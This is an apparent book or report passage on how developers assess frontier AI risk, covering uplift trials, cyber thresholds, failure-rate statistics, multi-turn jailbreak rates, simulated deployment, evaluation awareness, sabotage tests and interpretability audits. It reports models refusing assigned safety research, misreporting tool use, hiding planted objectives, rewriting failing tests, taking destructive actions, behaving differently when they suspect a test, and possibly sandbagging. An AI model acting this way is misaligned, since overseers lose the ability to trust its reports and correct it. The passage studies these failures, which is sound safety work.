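The benchmarks so far test a model by itself. If the feared harm is that a model will help a novice make a virus, the most direct safe test is to give novices the model and a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either frontier models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

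The main measure was how many participants completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly hindered participants or greatly helped them. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

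Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and the AI group got further through most of the procedures. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants had trouble getting accurate help from the AI models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

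The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores did not make novices into competent virologists in the summer of 2025. It cannot show how much later models could help novices, because those models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and their users may have learned to ask better questions. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial remains useful as a baseline, since a later trial with the same tasks could show how much has changed. But the results came out almost six months after the last session, and the companies had released newer models by then.

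### When a company cannot rule the danger out

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability without proof that it did. The model was the first to pass the company's "canary thresholds" on all three tests, and OpenAI said it therefore could not rule out the capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, posting that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

The rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Once a model passes the trigger, the developer has to either show that it lacks the capability or add the safeguards, whereas normally someone has to show that a product is dangerous before its maker must restrict it. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model has the capability at one in ten. Safeguards are worth having if the harm they would prevent is more than ten times their cost, as it probably is for an attack on a power grid.

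No test can prove that an ability is absent, so without a trigger the rule would treat every model as dangerous. The trigger needs a safety margin, partly because scores vary by chance. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test linked with consistency, the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent. The newer model did much better on the network scenarios, passing 12 of 15 against 8, but the small gap on CVE-Bench shows how easily a strict cut-off could separate two similar models. The margin also has to cover progress between tests. In November 2025 OpenAI had placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High while expecting models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and less than three months later it was applying High safeguards.

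OpenAI used the rule again on 7 August for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, this time for the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued testing.

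OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known weaknesses. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown weaknesses. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the machine. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before tightening security, it would have worked with a model this capable under weaker controls for 25 more days.

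The objection to the rule is that it burdens people because of dangers that may not exist. After the High rating, OpenAI rerouted suspicious-looking traffic to a less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Some of the people affected are defenders trying to fix the weaknesses that attackers look for. A rival without such a rule can offer a product that interrupts its customers less.

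Defenders of the rule can reply that it did not stop either release. It required safeguards, and a company can relax those when it has better evidence, but it cannot undo a successful attack. The rule also gives the company a reason to pay for better tests, because uncertainty now costs it money. I don't think this reply applies to every case.

A company that chooses which capability levels trigger its safeguards can set those levels so high that no model reaches them. If the safeguards do not work, the company spends money on them without gaining any protection.

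### Assessing the coding agent

Suppose the company with the coding agent starts with one harm, that a customer with no special skill uses the agent to break into another business's servers. The company pays security experts to write 40 new break-in tasks, which it keeps private. The experts judge that a system able to solve half of the tasks would give such a customer real help. To leave a margin, the company decides to act if the agent solves 40 per cent of them. The figures are invented.

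| How the company runs and scores the test | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| One attempt per task, safeguards on | 12 (30%) |
| The same results, with 6 refusals counted as successes | 18 (45%) |
| Safeguards off, better tools, up to 16 attempts | 23 (58%) |
| The same results, without 3 successes by a route the experts had not planned | 20 (50%) |

Only the first result would have cleared the agent. The last row raises the same question as METR's three readings, but here it is easier to answer. An agent that finds an unplanned way into a server has done what an intruder would do, so the company should count those three successes. Because the company cannot rule out the capability, it has to assume that the agent has it.

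Next the company tests the safeguards. Its testers disguise 200 harmful requests as ordinary work, and the agent carries out 10 of them, or 5 per cent. If one in 10,000 of the million daily tasks is a disguised attack, there are 100 attempts a day and five succeed, or one task in 200,000. If each success did serious harm, the rate would be ten times the limit for a public release, which is one in two million, but well within the limit of one in 20,000 for a limited release.

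The 5 per cent figure is probably too low, because real attackers reword a request that the agent has refused. With 20 independent tries, an attacker would get through about 64 per cent of the time. The company can improve the safeguards and repeat this test within the four weeks before its rival's release, but it has no time for a trial like the one in the biology laboratory, which needed eight weeks for the sessions alone.

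## Estimating how the system will behave in use

The company may know that the coding agent can break into a server without knowing how often it will do damage in ordinary work. That depends on the agent's propensities and on what customers ask of it. The company can give the agent many realistic tasks and count the serious failures, but if these are rare, the count will usually be zero, which is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

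### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose the agent fails seriously in a share *p* of tasks. Its chance of completing one task without such a failure is 1 − *p*, and its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After a clean result, the company can rule out any *p* so high that the result would have been very unlikely. By convention, that means a chance below 5 per cent, so the upper bound on *p* is the value at which

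(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is three failures in 10,000 tasks, so at a million tasks a day the company can't rule out 300 serious failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the company would need about three million clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 a day.

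The highest tolerable rates for the three kinds of release translate into these numbers of tests:

| | Highest tolerable rate of serious harm | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 1 in 20,000 tasks | 60,000 |
| Public release | 1 in 2 million tasks | 6 million |
| Open weights, first year only | 1 in 365 million tasks | About 1.1 billion |

If the company has the machines to serve a million tasks a day, in six days it could run the six million tests needed for a public release. It would have far more trouble finding six million realistic tasks and judging the results.

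The number of independent tests may also be smaller than it looks. A company that writes 100 tasks and runs each of them 100 times gets 10,000 results that cover only 100 situations. If the agent fails only in certain situations, the bound is closer to 3 in 100. And if the program that grades the results misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Attackers, long conversations and changed tools

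The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the requests the agent will get in use. Attackers break this assumption by searching for requests that the agent fails on.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for Cisco, compares attacks made in a single prompt with attacks spread over a conversation. It covers 15 closed models, tested with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Cisco reports that single prompts got past GPT-5.4's safeguards 2.74 per cent of the time and conversations 24.68 per cent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10 and 73.35 per cent. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

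The company can't estimate how often multi-turn attacks will succeed by multiplying its single-prompt score by a standard factor. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that, compared with single prompts, multi-turn attacks had nine times the success rate against GPT-5.4 and four times the rate against Gemini 3 Pro, but a lower rate against all three of Amazon's Nova models. The rate also varied with a model's settings: multi-turn attacks succeeded 88 per cent of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on.

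Anthropic similarly argued in a paper of 13 November that tests with one prompt and one answer can miss harm that develops gradually. Business Standard describes one example, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, and each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the answers of the model under test. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

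A model's average refusal rate across conversation turns can be much higher than the share of conversations in which it refuses every harmful request. Reflection, an AI company, states in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged across conversation turns and kinds of harm. If that average applied to conversations of five harmful requests, the share in which the model refused or redirected all five could be anywhere from about 45 to 89 per cent, depending on how the failures cluster. A customer needs that share to judge whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

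Anthropic also warned against judging a model by its refusals alone. Ryan explains in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test but fail people who need help. A coding agent that refused every request to delete a file would have the same problem. Anthropic therefore recommends also measuring unnecessary refusals. Reflection did this when it reported that its model complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless requests.

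Connecting a model to new tools and instructions can change its behaviour even if the request stays the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested several models on harmful requests, first alone and then inside agents built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 alone refused 98.7 per cent of the directly worded requests. It refused 95.3 per cent inside an agent called STELLA, but only 18.7 per cent inside another, DrugAgent. The newer GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 94.0 per cent alone to 39.3 per cent inside DrugAgent. A refusal rate measured on the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how a product will behave once customers connect their own tools to it. The refusal figures don't measure harm, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

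### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

A test that records only whether the agent failed discards information about how likely it was to fail. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the customer's database on some task will almost certainly pass if it attempts the task once, just like an agent that would never delete it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query in a test set will produce the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the even higher ones that a much larger number of queries would contain.

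These invented figures show how this could work for the coding agent. The company estimates the chance of a deleted database for each of 10,000 test tasks. It finds 100 tasks where the chance is above one in 100,000, ten where it is above one in 10,000, and one where it is above one in 1,000. Each time the chance rises tenfold, the number of tasks falls tenfold. If the pattern continues, the million tasks run each day will include about ten with a chance above one in 100 and one with a chance above one in ten. Adding up the chances gives slightly more than one deleted database a day. That is at least twice the tolerable rate for a public release, although running each of the 10,000 test tasks once would almost certainly have produced no deleted databases.

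Jones and colleagues report that they could predict how often such high-risk queries would occur even when their test set contained none. The accuracy of these predictions depended heavily on the shape of the curve they extended. When they assumed a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, they moderately underestimated the extreme probabilities and underestimated the frequency of high-risk queries by a very large factor. Their preferred method, which fits only the extreme end of the data, was much more accurate.

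The company would have to estimate very small probabilities to use this method. Jones and colleagues made that easier by estimating the probability of informative keywords instead of whole outputs. But a coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it deletes anything, so the company might have to run each task thousands of times. The extrapolation also assumes that customers will send the same mix of tasks as the testers did, so it can't account for attackers who seek out the worst queries.

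### Simulated deployment

A company with a product already in use can take its test tasks from real customers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this approach at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers first removed identifying details from the conversations and picked user messages at random. For each message, they deleted everything that came after it and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A separate grader model counted the known kinds, and the researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts. After the release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model to check the forecasts' accuracy.

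The main trial covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across 60 comparisons covering three models, predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of observed rates, and the correlation between them on a logarithmic scale was 0.91.

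OpenAI's usual tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Simulated deployment was right in 92 per cent of the same cases.

But for GPT-5.4, the researchers could have done about as well by assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same as in the previous model. Simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so the old rates were already close. Of the 11 rates that had changed by at least half, simulation predicted 8 more accurately. Developers most need a forecast when rates change this much, but they don't know beforehand which rates will.

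The largest error concerned a behavior the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between their test system and the real one, such as in how tools behaved, and less of it to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

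The habit had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but the habit is a single, fairly common fault that they knew about when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, and found none that did. At a million tasks a day, a fault just below that level would still occur about 30 times a day. The 3/*n* rule also applies to simulated conversations. As Williams and colleagues point out, a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in one million simulated ones.

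Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because their work depends on files, programs and websites that may have changed since the work was recorded. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A realistic simulation should give better forecasts, but the researchers did not report how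 well their forecasts for a new agent matched its later behaviour.

The company could apply the method to records from its previous coding agent. Suppose it replays 200,000 tasks and finds 20 in which the new agent rewrites a failing test, or one in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, it should expect about 100 cases daily. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of five, the true number could be from 20 to 500. An error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean 2,100. If the new agent also has permissions that its predecessor lacked, the old records will contain no tasks that use them.

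A new company has no such records. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on it for the three GPT-5 models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they came from ChatGPT users, so they may represent other companies' customers less well.

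### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real use.

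In a prompted measure of evaluation awareness, researchers ask the model directly whether it is being tested. This shows whether the model can recognise a test, but not whether it did so while working on the task. For a spontaneous measure, researchers search the model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks appeared in 0.018 per cent of GPT-5.2's real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of its alignment tests. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the spontaneous measure gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises tests.

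The two measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the problem was shrinking. Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity, but none of the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried detected it reliably.

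### The UK institute's sabotage tests

The UK institute had to deal with this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5) in a simulated AI company as research assistants. Their tasks included producing training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and choosing a monitor for a model's output. Each task gave the assistant opportunities to do poor work on purpose.

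The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the assistant was changing itself or another model, and whether it worked alone. Another AI model played the user and wrote the tools' responses. If the assistant refused or suspected a test, this second model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again.

To find out how models recognised their tests, the researchers used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran summaries of the same tasks through their simulation and asked the three Claude models to identify the simulated version in each pair. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the simulated surroundings were convincing. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were higher than in everyday work.

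The institute accepts that this second problem may be partly unavoidable. A request that no real user has yet made gives a model good reason to suspect a test. Developers can make routine test tasks look authentic by copying real ones, but they have nothing to copy for the rare and dangerous situations they most need to know about.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without its reasoning mode and 17.1 per cent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the institute could not see that model's full reasoning.

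Both of the newer Claude models often refused to help with the safety research. One reason they gave was that the work would make a model less likely to report wrongdoing. Refusals reduce the evidence about sabotage, because an open refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the task. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the institute's report, on the grounds that the research involved deception.

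Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. Redwood Research argues that a clean result should reassure people only to the extent that the test would have detected a misaligned model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model would sabotage its work. A clean result reduces that chance to about 1 per cent if the company's tests would catch nine such models in ten, but only to about 9 per cent if they would catch one in ten. The company could estimate how many its tests would catch by running them on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

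A test result that reveals a harmful propensity also needs careful interpretation. Suppose evaluators give two coding agents work in a simulated environment where each could carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install). Nobody asks them to attack, but one agent does so in 30 per cent of runs and the other in 7 per cent.

To forecast attacks in ordinary use, a developer has to multiply each figure by the share of real tasks that offer an opportunity to attack, because the test gave the agents that opportunity and most tasks would not. If that share were one in 100,000 for the coding agent, there would be ten opportunities a day. An agent with the higher rate would attack about three times a day, and one with the lower rate about once every day and a half. The developer would need evidence for both the attack rate and the share, and the share is probably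 harder to estimate for a new product.

### How well models recognise tests

The UK institute also contributed to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing how well models recognise tests. In it, 12 models had to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest in each company's family did best.

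Wording that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 questions for the combination of up to five that best brought out each model's ability. A fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest models.

Another distortion came from which models had produced the records of real use. Every model that judged the records rated Claude Opus 4.5's work the most lifelike, whatever the task, so a collection with many of its records could change the rankings. Li and colleagues tried replacing the last messages in a conversation with new ones from the model under test, much as simulated deployment does. Traces of the original model's style persisted even after they replaced nine messages, so they corrected for the difference statistically instead.

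Smaller models are worse at recognizing when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, while people given a similar task in earlier research scored 0.819. Training models to follow instructions improved recognition more than increasing their size did.

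Much of this apparent awareness was familiarity with a format. A further experiment used prompts from Devbunova (2026), in which some real requests are written like benchmark questions and some test questions are written casually. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had done well earlier fell to about chance. They had been recognising multiple-choice questions and similar features rather than the purpose of the request. A developer could keep such models from recognising its tests by changing the layout. This may not work on a frontier model, since some of the models in the UK institute's tests pointed to the stakes of the task.

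### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a release decision only if the model then acts differently. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same 200 harmful requests, both plain and with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. One would expect the first drop if models behave better when tested, but since compliance also fell in the second case, both introductions may simply have made the models more careful.

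The effects also varied greatly between models. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant change. When the researchers graded the answers by keyword search instead of with an AI model, only one combination showed such a change. A company that graded tests by keyword could easily conclude that awareness made no difference.

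Donnelly and colleagues also review studies that tried to directly change models' awareness of being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added passages about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them, which changed how often the model took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A further study found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but the link may not be causal, because a model that thinks harder about a request might be more likely both to notice the test and to refuse.

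These findings may be compatible, because the researchers studied different models and behaviours. Hiding an action from a supervisor makes sense only if someone may be watching, so awareness could plausibly affect covert actions more than answers to questions. The company can't settle the matter for its own agent using results from other models, but it can repeat some of its tests with the telltale features removed and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

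Developers are also trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated the open tool the UK institute had built its simulation on, to make the scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests. But realistic tests can be dangerous. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. An agent that finds its connection cut off may be more likely to suspect a test.

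### What a limited release would add

In the worst case, the company's agent behaves well whenever it can recognise a test, so those tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. If it could recognise 98.9 per cent of them, the lowest rate that GPT-5.2 reached on conventional tests, only 110 of the 10,000 clean tests would be informative. The upper bound from the 3/*n* rule would then rise from 300 serious failures a day to about 27,000. This is surely too pessimistic, since a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily notice it while working or act on it. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which the company has probably not checked.

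A limited release gives the company evidence without this problem, because the tasks are real. At 10,000 tasks a day, the 20 customers would give the agent 280,000 tasks in the four weeks before the rival's release. If their programmers found no serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 93,000, or 11 failures a day at a million tasks a day. That result would comfortably justify continuing the limited release but not a public one, for which the company would need six million tasks without a serious failure, or 600 days at the same pace. Since these customers have no reason to attack the agent, even 600 days without a serious failure would be little evidence of how it responds to people who do.

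## Examining the model's internal workings and written reasoning

A model that recognises a test can change its answers, but disguising the computation that produces them would probably be much harder. Interpretability therefore offers a check that does not depend on the model behaving honestly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares relying on behaviour alone to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You may learn something from how he answers, but you would not rely on it.

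If the coding agent completes 10,000 test tasks without rewriting a failing test, engineers may be able to tell from its internal activity whether it had no tendency to do so or held back because someone might be checking. But they can only examine the activity that their test inputs produce. If a fault stays dormant until the model sees an input that nobody can supply, as in Hubinger's example of the 617-digit number, they may find nothing unusual.

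### Probes, features and interventions

While a model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every word, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one task to the next. Researchers can record and alter the activations.

The simplest tool is a probe, a formula that predicts something about the model from its activations. To build one for the coding agent, engineers could collect 1,000 runs in which it rewrote a failing test and 1,000 in which it repaired the program, and record the activations just before it acted. They would multiply each activation by a number and add up the results, choosing the numbers so that the total is high for the first group and low for the second. If the formula separates runs that weren't used to build it, the activations contain information about what the agent is about to do. But if most of the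 rewritten tests were in Python and most of the repaired programs weren't, the probe may only detect Python. Engineers also need examples of a fault to build a probe for it, so they can't build one for a fault they haven't thought of.

To look for unexpected faults, researchers need some way to list what the activations represent. Single units in the network are little help, because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Amodei explains that a model can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns, chosen from a very large stock:

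activations = *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + error.

Each *d* is a pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each *f* is its strength at that moment. Nearly all the strengths are zero. To name a feature, a researcher or another AI system reads the passages in which it is strongest. Anthropic has found features for hedging and for music that expresses discontent. It identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3 per cent. Researchers also can't see what is in the error term.

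A feature may be active during a behaviour without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers strengthen or weaken the feature and run the model again. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how several features affect one another. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas, then combined that with "capital" to activate one for Austin.

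An intervention can still leave two explanations open. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of being tested inside Claude Opus 4.6, the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse and would therefore protect people outside tests too.

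### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test these tools by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned the scoring systems used in training would reward, including exploiting those systems' errors. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its objective was or how it had acquired it, and three identified the objective. Amodei reports that some of the teams made good use of interpretability.

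The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it prompts. That is a good reason to give auditors more access, but four teams are too few to separate the effects of the data, the weights and the teams' skill. Training data may also be more useful in such a game than in practice. The teams could find documents related to the planted objective in the training data, while the goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from a reward signal, which an auditor who read only the training texts could miss.

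People cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 altered models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half had learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using either examples of answers that did not admit it or a stronger method that also penalised admissions.

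The investigator could chat with a model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are the average success rates across all the models, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool:

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
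| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the openings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus an intervention meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's input and output text. Tools that use internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

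One of the planted behaviours resembles the coding agent's possible fault. Faced with an impossible programming problem, the model wrote the answers that the tests expected into its code and presented the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found cases in which useful evidence did not lead to the right hypothesis. In a more successful case, features helped the investigator discover a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. With either of two text-based tools, the investigator discovered it in 15 of 16.

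A more capable investigator than Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, would probably do better with the same clues. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by a little extra training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during ordinary training. Their scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. The honesty intervention often made models admit to faults they did not have, which would be a serious problem for a company deciding whether to delay a release.

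Text-based tools failed in a 2025 auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, where investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed. An auditor therefore has reason to use both text-based tools and tools that examine the model's internal workings, but no reason to assume that looking inside the model will always help.

### What Anthropic did with its findings

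Anthropic has reported work on its models' internals in several of its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes how Anthropic used features linked to cheating, deception and evaluation awareness to search samples of the model's training. The search flagged transcripts in which one of these features was in the top 1 per cent of its usual range, according to the companion notes *White-Box Interpretability*. In one transcript, a feature that Anthropic had labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label summarises the texts in which the feature appears and is not evidence that the model felt guilty.

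Anthropic also changed the model's emotion features and found that strengthening positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. A developer could hardly have guessed this link from a count of destructive actions, and it suggests a change to try in training.

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card, says Anthropic's analysis of the internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This matters for the company with the coding agent because an agent that deletes a database by mistake may need to become more skilled, while one that represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead has a problem that greater skill could make worse. Anthropic (2026) still rated the overall alignment risk as very low and released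 the model.

Anthropic raised that rating to low with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to its *System Card* (2026), it did so because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, not because it had found something inside the model. Anthropic also limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users because of evidence about the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. The card's analysis of internals appears alongside a check for sandbagging in a chapter on how far to trust the alignment assessment, so interpretability serves as a check on the behavioural tests.

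Three weeks later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios, as its most comprehensive alignment test. METR (2026) also tested the model before release, but assessed only its effect on AI research, not its alignment. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the rating was still low for the newer Mythos 5.2, although that model's greater ability to act covertly had weakened parts of Anthropic's argument.

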